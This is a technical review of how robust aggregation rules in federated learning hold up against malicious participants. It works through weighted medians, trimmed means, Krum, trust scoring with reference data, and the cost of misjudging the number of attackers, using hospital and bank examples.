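To find the weighted median of a parameter, the coordinator sorts the centres' values and adds up their data shares, starting from the lowest value, until the total reaches one half. The value at which this happens is the median. In the skin data, centre 0 holds 53.4% and the other five centres together hold 46.6%, so the total can only reach one half at centre 0's value, and the weighted median is always centre 0's update.

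The weighted geometric median behaves the same way. It weights each participant by its data share, and centre 0's share is larger than the other five combined, so the result is always the point centre 0 submits.

Malkani calls this a dictatorship, and it does harm even when centre 0 is honest. Switching from the plain data-weighted average to the weighted median cuts accuracy from 74.3% to 43.1% at centre 1 and from 48.8% to 33.5% at centre 4. Under these two rules, the five smaller centres would lose at most 0.7 points of accuracy on their own patients by leaving the federation.

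A hospital can also have no influence on the result when no single hospital holds a majority of the records. In the heart data, any two of Cleveland, Hungary and VA hold more than half of the records, so the weighted median is always the middle value of those three, whatever Switzerland sends. Malkani measured Switzerland's influence under this rule as zero. The worst-served hospital's score was 58.8%, compared with 69.8% under the ordinary median.

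With weights like these, the limit of one half applies to the attackers' share of the data, as the two-worlds argument implied, and centre 0 alone holds more than half. In its theory for participants of unequal size, *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2023) likewise measures the strength of an attack by the attackers' share of participants or their share of records, whichever is larger.

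Their own rule is stricter with large participants. An average over many records should be less noisy, so a large participant far from the others looks suspicious. That reasoning works if everyone's data come from the same source. In the skin data, the largest centre is unusual but honest, so this kind of rule could easily mistake it for an attacker.

A coordinator can keep some of the benefit of data weights by filtering first and weighting afterwards. Malkani's weighted trimmed mean and weighted Multi-Krum choose which values to drop by counting each participant once, so no participant can use its size to get past the filter. They then take a weighted average of the remaining values.

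### Average losses from one attacker

Malkani tested one attacker at a time and averaged the losses over all attackers and attacks. With plain equal-weight averaging, the model lost 6.6 points on heart disease, 8.8 on breast cancer and 9.4 on skin lesions. With robust rules, it lost 1.5 to 2.9 points on breast cancer and 2.2 to 5.5 on skin lesions.

With four heart hospitals, the equal-weight robust rules hardly helped. The plain average ended at 64.3%, and the median, geometric median and centered clipping ended between 64.1% and 65.0%. The data-weighted versions did better, losing 4.6 to 4.9 points on average, while the weighted plain average lost 7.6.

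Robust rules can also reduce performance when every institution is honest. On skin lesions, the plain average scores 49.6% without an attack and 40.2% with one. The median scores 44.3% without an attack, about five points below the plain average, and loses another 2.2 to 5.5 points under attack, ending between 38.8% and 42.1%. It may therefore not beat the plain average even when there is an attacker. Centered clipping starts higher than the median and ends between 43.9% and 47.2% under attack.

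These comparisons flatter the plain average, because most of the attacks send updates of ordinary size rather than enormous ones.

### Missing data or damage from the attack?

Malkani's control runs, in which the attacker is absent, make it possible to split the total loss in two:

- The loss from missing data is the difference between the run where everyone is honest and the control.
- The attack damage is the difference between the control and the attacked run.

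In nearly all of these runs, the remaining hospitals processed the same records in the same order, so chance differences between runs mostly cancel out.

The table shows what happens on skin lesions when centre 0 attacks. The last column subtracts both losses from the starting score.

| Rule | Everyone honest | Lost with the missing data | Lost to the attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
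| Plain average | 49.6 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 30.5 |
| Median | 44.3 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 33.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 35.1 |
| Geometric median | 44.2 | 7.7 | 3.3 | 33.2 |
| Centered clipping | 49.4 | 10.4 | 2.9 | 36.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 48.0 | 13.5 | −2.0 | 36.5 |
| Plain average, data weights | 54.8 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 21.3 |
| Median, data weights | 48.9 | 11.4 | 25.1 | 12.4 |
| Geometric median, data weights | 49.0 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 14.9 |
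| Centered clipping, data weights | 54.6 | 15.6 | 16.1 | 22.9 |
| Trimmed mean, weighted after filtering | 48.8 | 12.1 | 3.0 | 33.7 |
| Multi-Krum, weighted after filtering | 52.7 | 17.5 | 1.7 | 33.5 |

For the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centered clipping with equal weights, missing data lowered performance by 7.5 to 10.4 points and the attack by only 2.3 to 3.8. The total drop of 11 to 13 points, seen alone, might wrongly suggest that the defences had failed.

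Under the attack, the weighted median loses 25.1 points and does no better than guessing, because the coordinator adopts centre 0's false update unchanged. With weighted centered clipping, the honest centres still influence the result, but centre 0 has 53.4% of the weight at every step. The two rules that filter updates before weighting them lose at most 3.0 points.

The same weighted median had an average attack damage of 0.0 points when the attacking pair did not include centre 0, because it ignored the other centres anyway. If a test had happened to use only centres 3 and 4 as attackers, the weighted median would have ranked as the best rule available.

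### What the control runs leave out

The control runs leave out centre 0 but use the same defence as the attacked runs, so they are missing more than centre 0's data. Multi-Krum still guards against one attacker and drops one of the five honest centres. When centre 0 attacks and Multi-Krum rejects it, all five honest centres stay in, which is why the attack appears to improve the score by 2.0 points.

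A stricter comparison is with the plain average of the five honest centres, which scores 49.6 − 10.6 = 39.0. Multi-Krum falls short of that by 2.5 points, centered clipping by 2.9, the trimmed mean by 3.9, the geometric median by 5.8 and the median by 6.0. These losses are still modest given that the attacker holds half the data, but the median's is clearly larger than the 3.8 points in the table.

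The problem is clearer in the heart data. When Cleveland attacks, the median loses 19.1 points to missing data and gains 0.3 from the attack. Without Cleveland, the plain average loses only 8.2 points and the data-weighted average only 1.9, although the same records are missing in all three cases. Most of the median's loss must therefore come from using a median on the three remaining hospitals, which get equal weight even though one has only 30 records.

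The balance also changes when the attacker is smaller. In the breast-cancer data, the Northeast holds 28.6% of the records, and its absence costs most rules 2 to 6 points. Its attack costs the plain average another 18.8 points and the equal-weight robust rules between 0.8 and 8.7. Data weights make this worse even though the Northeast is nowhere near a majority:

- The median's attack damage rises from 3.6 to 7.9 points.
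- The geometric median's rises from 6.9 to 14.5.
- Centered clipping's rises from 8.7 to 14.1.

Two attackers do more damage than one. In the skin lesion tests, when another centre joins centre 0 in attacking, the equal-weight median loses 6.9 points to the attack instead of 3.8, and centered clipping loses 6.2 instead of 2.9. In the breast cancer tests, the median loses 11.8 points when the attacking pair includes the Northeast.

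### A mild attack that harmed one hospital

The attack-damage figures above leave out ALIE because Malkani's program builds the false ALIE update from an average that includes the attacker's own honest update. The attack therefore restores some of the missing hospital's information, which distorted the comparison with the control by up to 24.9 points.

On the heart data, ALIE with a fixed shift of one standard deviation was the mildest attack on average. Compared with the run where everyone was honest, the worst-served honest hospital lost 0.3 points under the plain average, which is within the margin of error, but 9.5 points under the median and 10.0 under the weighted median.

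With three honest hospitals and one attacker, the plain average moves by only a quarter of a standard deviation. The median depends on the order of the values, and a false value near the middle can change which honest values determine it. A consortium that checked only its overall score would probably miss the damage, so each hospital has good reason to test every new model on its own patients.

### How far these results can be trusted

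Malkani is the only author, and others need to repeat the results, but the procedure was careful. Malkani set the rules for choosing learning rates and training lengths before the main runs, dated the two later changes, and published the code and every result. Malkani also reproduced FLamby's original heart-disease scores for all five seeds.

All the models were linear. For skin lesions, the hospitals trained only the last layer, on features from a fixed image network. This made tens of thousands of experiments feasible, but it lowered accuracy, and a full network has many more parameters in which to hide an attack.

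The test sets are small. Switzerland has 16 test patients, so one patient changes its score by more than six points. The breast-cancer test data contain 32 deaths, one of them in Canada and two in Europe. The published margins of error describe how much results vary between training runs with these same patients, so they don't measure how well a rule would do on new patients.

Malkani also assumes that hospitals report their record counts truthfully. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes an attack in which a participant declares more records than it has. The other three hospitals in the heart federation together have 456 training records, so Switzerland would need to claim only 457, instead of its actual 30, to control the weighted median by itself.

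### FedSECA on the skin-lesion data

Benjamin and colleagues tested their own rule, FedSECA, on the same six skin-lesion centres, with a full image network instead of a linear model. For each parameter, the participants first vote on whether it should go up or down. A participant's vote counts for more if its update usually points the same way as the others'. The coordinator then shortens large updates, keeps only the largest tenth of each participant's values, and averages those that agree with the vote. Every participant has the same nominal weight, however many records it has.

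The fourth and fifth centres, which together held about 13% of the images, were the attackers. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a class's cases that the model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

| Attack | Plain average | Centered clipping | Huber-loss rule | FedSECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
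| Copying an honest centre | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| ALIE | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Swapped labels | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Reversed average | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Greatly enlarged updates | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Each parameter pushed the wrong way | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| MinMax, which retunes its strength every round | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

FedSECA never collapses, but it scores a third lower than the plain average when nobody attacks. Benjamin and colleagues think it may discard fine detail that the model needs to tell similar lesions apart. Its overall average of 0.52 is the best of the twelve methods they compared. The Huber-loss rule of Zhao, Yu and Wan averages 0.51 and falls much less far below the plain average when nobody attacks. The 0.01 difference between the two overall averages probably means little, since FedSECA scored higher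 under ALIE than under no attack.

Like Malkani, Benjamin and colleagues find that when nobody attacks, Krum performs very poorly on skin lesions (0.22 here) and centered clipping does not hurt performance. Malkani recommends the equal-weight version of centered clipping as the best overall compromise, but here it fails against the last three attacks in the table, none of which Malkani tried. Benjamin and colleagues also used two attackers instead of one, and a different clipping radius might have helped. Until someone tests centered clipping against stronger attacks with several radii, there is too little evidence to consider it a safe default for a consortium.

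The skin data are the only medical data in the FedSECA study and the only data divided among real hospitals. For the other two tests, Benjamin and colleagues split small photographs among five participants and divided satellite images by region among seven.

### When a participant goes missing

A consortium might overlook a side effect of removing a suspect hospital. In *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality*, Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2026) studied non-malicious participants that crash or lose their connection. The coordinator used plain averaging. The federations had four, six or eight participants, and one participant usually took part in only two of 30 rounds.

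None of the participants in Stricker and colleagues' six datasets were hospitals or banks. Four of the datasets contained photographs, census records or forest-cover records, which they divided artificially among participants. The other two came from solar power stations. They treated each station as a participant in one and grouped stations into imaginary companies in the other.

When a participant drops out, its test cases usually disappear too, so the federation tests the model only on data from the participants that trained it, which inflates the score. Stricker and colleagues found this with photographs, tables and time series, and the effect was strongest when the missing participant had a class of cases that no other participant had. If a consortium expels a hospital and the model's score rises, the rise is therefore weak evidence that the hospital was harmful.

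The missing participant also gets a worse model. Extra members with similar data reduced this loss, while members that brought new classes of their own increased it. In Malkani's control runs, Hungary lost up to 34.4 points on its own heart patients when it left the federation, and one skin centre lost up to 42.0 points. Excluding an honest hospital could harm its patients more than many of the attacks in these tests.

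The timing of an absence also matters. In several datasets, the model recovered part of its lost quality when the absent participant came back for the last two rounds. The participant's return made little difference if it held a class that no other participant had.

### How thin the bank evidence is

*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) presents a framework for banking and healthcare but tests it only on synthetic data, with 12,000 records and 20 synthetic participants. About 30% of the records belong to the class that represents fraud or illness.

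Five of the 20 participants reverse their updates and double them. If honest updates are alike, the plain average then moves a quarter as far as it should, since (15 − 5 × 2)/20 = 0.25. The resulting model is 68% accurate, while always answering "no fraud" would give about 70%. Its F1 score is 0.030. The trimmed mean raises this to 0.393, compared with 0.722 for a federation without attackers.

Nayak then adds random noise to each update, a standard way to hide whether a particular participant's data went into the model. With noise, the trimmed mean's F1 score falls to 0.119. The trimmed mean relies on sorting the values, and noise scrambles their order. Banks and hospitals are likely to want both robust aggregation and this privacy protection, so the combination is worth testing on real data with fewer participants.

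Panth and Nigam (2026), in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, divide a public dataset of 284,807 card transactions among ten simulated banks. The jointly trained model finds 91.2% of the fraud, compared with an average of 68% for models trained at a single bank. Their system checks that each update is consistent with a tag the bank sends with it. They acknowledge that this does not detect malicious updates, because a bank can compute a correct tag for a false one.

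Studies involving real banks have not used real payments. Swift's experiments used ten million synthetic transactions, according to Payment Expert's *Swift pilots AI fraud shield as banks look for united defence* (2025).

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), Roth, Tickoo and colleagues from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY, Royal Bank of Canada and the security firm DeepTempo simulated five banks with 200,000 synthetic payments each. They report an average F1 score of 0.903 with plain averaging and 0.643 when each bank trained alone. They assumed that every bank was honest and did not test false updates.

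Their result is still a reason to expect trouble with robust rules. Each simulated bank saw mainly its own types of fraud, and much of the gain came from learning to recognise types missing from its own data. The first bank to meet a new kind of fraud will send an unusual update. The median and Krum tend to discount such updates, so they could remove part of the benefit of joining, even if no bank cheats.

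## What happens if the assumed number of attackers is wrong?

Most aggregation rules, including the trimmed mean and Krum, take the number of attackers as a setting. The guarantees so far apply when this setting is correct, but a real consortium has to guess it. Below, f̂ (read "f-hat") is the number of attackers the coordinator assumes, and f is still the actual number.

Chen and colleagues worked out that the protection may disappear altogether if f̂, the assumed number of attackers, is too low. If f̂ is too high, the protection holds, but the coordinator discards more honest information than necessary.

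### Guarding against too few

Suppose a sixth hospital joins the federation. Four honest hospitals still send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, and the other two both send 10. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 1 drops the 0.8 and only one of the 10s, so it returns

(1.0 + 1.1 + 1.5 + 10) / 4 = 3.4,

about three times the honest average of 1.1. If both attackers send a million, the result is about 250,000. With f̂ = 2, the coordinator drops both false values along with 0.8 and 1.0 and gets 1.3. Whatever the two attackers send, the result then stays between 0.9 and 1.3.

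Chen and colleagues prove that this failure can ruin a training run, whatever the starting model and the fixed step size. In their example, every honest participant has the same loss, w²/2, so w = 0 is best for all of them. The attackers send larger values each round, and the model moves further from zero each time.

Their theorem shows only that some rules with a guarantee for f̂ attackers fail against more than f̂. Multi-Krum with f̂ = 1 averages five of the six updates, so it must include at least one of the two false ones and fails like the trimmed mean. Krum still works with the same setting because it returns only the update with the lowest score. A false update far from the four honest ones always has at least three of them among its four neighbours, so it scores higher than any honest update. A consortium that might have set f̂ too low therefore needs to know how its own rule fails.

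Chen and colleagues also tested the trimmed mean on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 participants. In half of the tests, four of them sent random noise. The table shows accuracy in percent. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Assumed number f̂ | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
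| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one was almost as bad as having no defence. The noise was as likely to be positive as negative, so trimming three values at each end should miss a false value only when all four false values fall on the same side. That happens for about one parameter in eight, which was evidently enough to ruin the model.

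### Guarding against too many

A rule that withstands f̂ attackers also withstands any smaller number, with a robustness coefficient κ that is no larger. But preparing for attackers who aren't there has a cost. Chen and colleagues prove that if a rule can withstand f̂ attackers and only f are present, its κ is at least

f̂ / (n − f − f̂).

The proof resembles the earlier one for f̂ = f. Suppose there are six hospitals and f̂ = 2, and four hospitals send 0 while two send 1. The two that sent 1 could be attackers, in which case the honest four agree exactly, so the rule must return 0. If all six are honest, their average is 1/3 and their spread is 2/9. The rule still returns 0, so its squared error is 1/9, half the spread, and κ is at least 1/2. If one of the hospitals that sent 0 is an attacker, the honest average is 2/5 and the same calculation gives a lower bound of 2/3 on κ.

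The trimmed mean reaches this lower bound exactly. The argument is the same as when f̂ equals f, except that the result now cannot exceed the average of the n − f − f̂ highest honest values. Chen and colleagues' upper bound, for Krum with mixing, is 84 times the lower bound, which gives 56 for six hospitals with f̂ = 2 and one attacker.

The table gives the trimmed mean's κ for six hospitals. With f̂ = 0 it is the plain average.

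| Assumed number f̂ | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The choice of aggregation rule can matter more than the setting of f̂. Bareilles and colleagues prove that Multi-Krum's κ is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when it averages n − f updates and fewer than a third of the participants are attackers. For six hospitals, one of which is an attacker, this lower bound is 1. A trimmed mean with f̂ set too high, at 2, has a κ of 0.67, which is lower than Multi-Krum's even when Multi-Krum uses the correct f̂.

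More training doesn't remove the error. Chen and colleagues construct a problem in which w = −1 is best for f̂ honest hospitals and w = 0 is best for the rest. The rule ignores the f̂ hospitals every round, so the model either fails to improve or settles at 0. When it settles, the squared average gradient is f̂G²/(n − f − f̂), where G² is again the limit on the spread of the honest gradients. With six honest hospitals and f̂ = 2, the best model for the group is at −1/3, but a model that settles does so at 0, as it would if the two unusual hospitals had not joined the federation.

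### The price when nobody attacks

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* showed in 2020 that most robust rules can fail even with no attackers. In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved that, with no attackers, the squared error of any rule that withstands f̂ attackers is, in the worst case, at least f̂/(n − f̂) times the spread, which is Chen and colleagues' formula with f = 0. They also proved that the training error has a lower limit proportional to the same fraction.

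Yang and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with no attackers. When participants had very different data, raising the assumed number of attackers, f̂, from 0 to 7 cut accuracy from about 89% to about 40% under Multi-Krum and to 10% under the trimmed mean. Mixing each update with its nearest neighbours before trimming brought accuracy back to at most 86%, reached when the mixing step assumed only one attacker. In a similar test by Chen and colleagues, the trimmed mean still reached 43% with f̂ = 7, so the size of the loss depends on how the participants train.

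*ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (NJU MCG, 2025), a page from the research centre behind the paper, recommends using a robust rule for most of training and switching to plain averaging near the end if all the machines are healthy. This makes sense for a computing cluster where the main risk is a crash. But in a consortium, an attacker could behave well until the switch and then replace the model with a single update.

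### Why κ is not a loss of accuracy

κ limits only the error of the combined update, so a κ of 0.5 does not mean that the model loses half its accuracy. Suppose six honest hospitals send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, which have an average of 1.1 and a variance of about 0.057. With f̂ = 1, the trimmed mean returns 1.075, so the error is 0.025 and the guaranteed limit is 0.11. With f̂ = 2, it returns 1.05, so the error is 0.05 and the limit is 0.17.

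The effect of a wrong assumption on accuracy depends on the model and the data. In Malkani's tests without attackers, the equal-weight trimmed mean did worse than the plain average on skin lesions but better on heart disease.

A setting with a higher κ can give better accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' tests with very different data and f̂ = 4, the trimmed mean scored 48.5% without attackers and 54.6% with four, although the lower bound on κ rises from 0.33 to 0.5. This is probably because the coordinator always drops eight values per parameter. When four attackers send obvious noise, their values usually account for four of those eight, so the coordinator drops only four honest values instead of eight.

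### Choosing a setting for six hospitals

A federation of 100 can adjust f̂ in small steps, since going from 10 to 11 raises the no-attack coefficient only from 0.11 to 0.12. A federation of six can only choose 0, 1 or 2, with coefficients of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and one of three or four can only choose 0 or 1.

A compromise between f̂ = 1 and f̂ = 2 doesn't protect a small federation from two attackers either. If the coordinator gave the second-highest value half weight instead of dropping it, the attackers could still move the result as far as they liked by sending values twice as large. If it alternated between the two settings, they could distort the result in the rounds that use f̂ = 1.

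Suppose six hospitals believe there is a 90% chance that everyone is honest, an 8% chance of one attacker and a 2% chance of two. (Where such figures could come from is a separate problem.) They use the trimmed mean and take its κ as the cost whenever the guarantee holds. When there are more attackers than f̂, the cost is C, the harm from a model that the attackers control, in the same units. The expected costs are:

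- f̂ = 0: 0.10 · C
- f̂ = 1: 0.90 · 0.20 + 0.08 · 0.25 + 0.02 · C = 0.20 + 0.02 · C
- f̂ = 2: 0.90 · 0.50 + 0.08 · 0.67 + 0.02 · 1.00 = 0.52

| Cost C of a controlled model | f̂ = 0 | f̂ = 1 | f̂ = 2 | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 1.20 | 0.52 | 2 |

The best setting rises from 0 to 1 at C = 2.5 and from 1 to 2 at about C = 16. The second threshold depends heavily on the small chance of two attackers. If each hospital had an independent 1.5% chance of being compromised, the chance of exactly one attacker would still be about 8%, but the chance of two would be only 0.3%. Guarding against two would then be worthwhile only if C were above 98. The case for f̂ = 2 is therefore much stronger if one event, such as a break-in at a shared software supplier, could compromise two hospitals at once.

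Attackers who outnumber f̂ can choose a model that passes the usual tests but fails on particular patients. The hospitals could miss this failure and not know to train again, so the fact that a wildly wrong model is easy to notice doesn't justify a low C. C may be low, however, if the only realistic threat is mislabelled data. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* shows that robust rules can be too conservative against mislabelling when participants' data differ.

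Using κ as the cost also makes overprotection look worse than it usually is, because honest hospitals are unlikely to have the most damaging combination of updates by chance. Measured accuracy is a better basis for the decision if the consortium has it. Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough version for 16 participants, choosing between f̂ = 0 and f̂ = 4 when there are either no attackers or four:

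- With very different data, protection costs 17.1 points if nobody attacks and saves 44.6 if four participants do. It raises expected accuracy only if the chance of an attack is above 28%.
- With similar data, it costs 2.3 points and saves 65.8, so a 3.4% chance is enough.

These figures cover only accuracy under one crude attack, but they show why a consortium should measure how much its members' updates differ before deciding how many attackers to guard against.

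### Rules that do not ask for the number

The median has no f̂ to set, but it is the same as the trimmed mean with f̂ at its maximum, so it always makes the most cautious choice. For six hospitals, its κ is 0.5 with no attackers, 0.67 with one and 1 with two. A consortium that chooses the median because it doesn't know f accepts the κ that results from guarding against almost half of its members, and the median's guarantee still requires f to be below n/2.

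The geometric median doesn't need f̂ in its formula either, but the proofs still depend on f. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, allow up to q faulty machines out of m, provided that 2(1 + ε)q ≤ m for a small fixed ε > 0. This means the faulty machines must always be a minority, though they may change from round to round. For six hospitals, the published upper bound on the geometric median's κ is 1 with no attackers, 6.25 with one and 16 with two.

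The coordinator can also estimate f from the updates. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (Yang and Imam, 2025) does this with ArKrum, a variant of Krum. For each update, the coordinator sorts the squared distances to the others, looks for the point where they jump, and treats the updates beyond it as false. Yang and Imam found that their earlier version tended to underestimate f when some updates were extreme. For example, if the attackers among the six hospitals send 10 and 1,000, the squared distances from the honest update of 1.0 are 0.01, 0.04, 0.25, 81 and 998,001. The largest jump is before the last number, so the coordinator counts one attacker instead of two.

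ArKrum removes extreme values before looking for the jump. It still assumes that 2f + 2 < n, and Yang and Imam tested it with 100 participants, 48 of them malicious. In a federation of six, each estimate uses only five distances. An honest hospital with unusual patients can create a jump, and an attacker can avoid creating one by staying close to the honest updates.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, have the coordinator learn how much weight to give each participant. Each round has two exchanges:

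1. The participants send their gradients, and the coordinator uses the current weights to compute a trial model.
2. The participants report their losses and gradients on the trial model. The coordinator shifts weight towards those with low losses and with first-round gradients that point the same way as the group's new gradient, then updates the model with the new weights.

The coordinator limits an attacker's influence by capping each participant's weight at t and giving nonzero weight to at most s participants. If it assumes f̂ attackers among n participants and sets t = 1/(n − f̂) and s = n − f̂, it must exclude exactly f̂ participants and weight the rest equally. With six hospitals and f̂ = 1, it excludes one hospital every round even if all six are honest. A higher t lets the weights vary but also lets an attacker gain more influence.

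The method did well in tests with 200 participants, up to 40% of them malicious. In a smaller demonstration with ten participants, it quickly reduced the attackers' weights and kept them low. The main robustness theorem requires at least 2f + 2 participants, where f is the number of attackers, and assumes that no false gradient is longer than the longest honest one. Its error bound grows with f. Under these conditions, the theorem covers one attacker among five hospitals but not two, and it doesn't cover even one attacker among three hospitals.

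## Can a federation do without an honest majority?

The limit of one half on malicious participants applies when the coordinator has only their messages. Suppose two hospitals each send an update of 1 and two each send 101, but the coordinator also has a few patient records of its own. If training on those records gives an update of about 3, the coordinator has good reason to believe the first two hospitals. Parsa and colleagues learn how much weight to give each participant, but this cannot replace outside information, because attackers can report false losses as easily as false updates.

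### Scoring updates by direction

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the coordinator a small, clean reference dataset, typically 100 examples. In each round, the coordinator does the following:

1. It trains the current model on the reference dataset, as a participant would, and gets its own update g₀.
2. It compares the direction of each participant's update gᵢ with that of g₀, using the cosine similarity cᵢ = ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖). This is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.
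3. It gives each update a trust score of cᵢ, or zero if cᵢ is negative.
4. It rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score.

Suppose five hospitals train a model with two parameters, three of them are malicious, and g₀ is (1, 0). The honest hospitals send (4, 3) and (3, 4), which earn trust scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The attackers all send (−10, 0), which earns a score of zero. The aggregated update is (0.71, 0.69), which points in almost exactly the same direction as the honest average.

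The result can never point against g₀ or be longer than g₀, but a malicious majority can still control any direction in which g₀ is zero. If the three attackers send (3, −4) instead, each scores 0.6 and the result is (0.65, −0.15), so the second parameter moves the wrong way.

Cao and colleagues prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one, however many participants are malicious. They assume that the loss is strongly convex and that the reference data and every participant's data come from the same source. The bound shrinks as the reference dataset grows, but it does not depend on the number of honest participants. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that honest participants add anything to what the coordinator could learn alone.

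The experiments are more encouraging. Cao and colleagues used 30 to 100 participants, usually with 20% of them malicious. When handwritten digits were divided unevenly among participants, one attack raised the trimmed mean's error to 23% and the median's to 43%, while FLTrust's error never exceeded 6%. When the digits were divided evenly, FLTrust's error was 4% even with 60% of participants malicious. The only medical data were images of colorectal cancer tissue, divided among 40 simulated participants. On these images, attacks raised FLTrust's error from 10% to at most 14%.

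### Choosing updates by their loss

A coordinator with reference data can also test each participant's model directly. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only an honest coordinator and one honest participant. The coordinator computes each model's loss on the reference data, splits the models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and averages the models in the low-loss group.

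The proof sketch covers a simpler version, in which the coordinator adopts the single model with the lowest reference loss. Even if the adopted model is false, its reference loss is no higher than any honest model's. If the reference loss is always within δ of the true loss, the adopted model's true loss is therefore at most the average true loss of the honest models plus 2δ.

Averaging a whole group is riskier. If three honest models have losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and two false ones have losses of 2 and 1,000, the split puts the model with a loss of 1,000 in one group and the other four in the second. One attacker can thus get another's false model accepted by submitting an extreme one. The experiments did not test this trick, because each attacker acted independently. With ten participants, five of them malicious, and similar data at each, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs stayed at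 about 65% under three attacks, compared with 67% without an attack.

In *FedGreed*, Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025) choose the group more carefully. The coordinator starts with the model that has the lowest reference loss, then keeps averaging in the next best as long as the loss of the average falls. They tested this with ten participants whose data differed either mildly or strongly. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

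| Malicious participants out of ten | Mild differences, swapped labels | Mild differences, noise | Strong differences, swapped labels | Strong differences, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2 | 63.4 | 43.5 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 37.6 | 10.1 |
| 8 | 52.5 | 32.8 | 17.4 | 10.2 |

Without an attack, accuracy was about 65% when the data differed mildly and 50% when they differed strongly. Five attackers out of ten therefore did little harm when the differences were mild, but three attackers sending noise were enough to ruin the model when the differences were strong.

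Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a participant with very skewed data may make almost no progress on the reference data, so its model can look much like noise. The check can then do worse than a rule that uses no reference data. On a set of clothing images, with strong differences between participants' data and three attackers sending noise, FedGreed reached 19% accuracy, while Multi-Krum, which was given the number of attackers, reached 80%.

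### Does the reference dataset represent every hospital?

A hospital that treats a disease missing from the reference data is in the same position as those skewed participants. In the two-parameter example, an honest hospital that sends (0, 5) gets a trust score of zero, even if its data are good.

*FoggyTrust* (2026) argues that one reference dataset may not represent all participants when their data differ, and proposes relying on groups with similar data instead. In a federation of five, such groups might have only one or two members. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) describes a coordinator that compares each participant with the others in the same round rather than with a fixed standard. The coordinator still accepted fewer honest updates when labels were very unevenly distributed. The published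 acceptance rates don't show whether small or unusual participants were most affected, which a hospital would want to know before joining.

Someone also has to supply the data. Cao and colleagues suggest paying people to label digits, and mention that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard. Scans need clinicians to label them, and must come from patients whose data the coordinator is allowed to hold. If one member donates the scans, its data set the standard for a good update, so a miscoded feed there could make the defence penalise everyone else's good updates. Banks also have the problem that fraud is rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no fraud.

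Even 100 examples is a lot for a small federation. The four hospitals in FLamby's heart-disease dataset have 486 training records between them, and two have fewer than 100 each. FedGreed's CIFAR-10 tests used 5,000 reference images, as many as the average participant had. *FedGuard* (2025) describes a method meant to need less trusted data and to tolerate large differences between participants.

### If the reference data are good enough, why federate?

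A dataset that is too poor to train a good model can still be good enough for judging other participants' updates. In one of Cao and colleagues' tests, a model trained only on the reference digits had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, tested this with deliberately bad reference data. For handwritten character recognition, the coordinator had 900 images made from a computer font. For CIFAR-10, it had 900 photographs from another collection that contained no frogs, one of the ten classes. Training on this data alone gave about 22% accuracy on each task.

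In each round, the coordinator estimates how much each update would improve its reference loss and drops the worst half. It takes the geometric median of the rest, limits its length, and trains the result a little further on its own data. With 60% of participants malicious and very uneven data, this method reached 74% to 77% accuracy on handwriting, compared with 85% without an attack. Filtering without the extra training gave 2%, and the extra training without filtering gave less than 10%. On the photographs, the full method reached only 33% to 45%, compared with about 71% without an attack.

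These results answer the objection for large federations, at least on simple images. Mai and colleagues simulated 450 and 1,000 participants, with 20 taking part in each round, so there were many honest contributions to recover. A federation of five with three attackers has only two honest hospitals, so they can gain much less over training alone.

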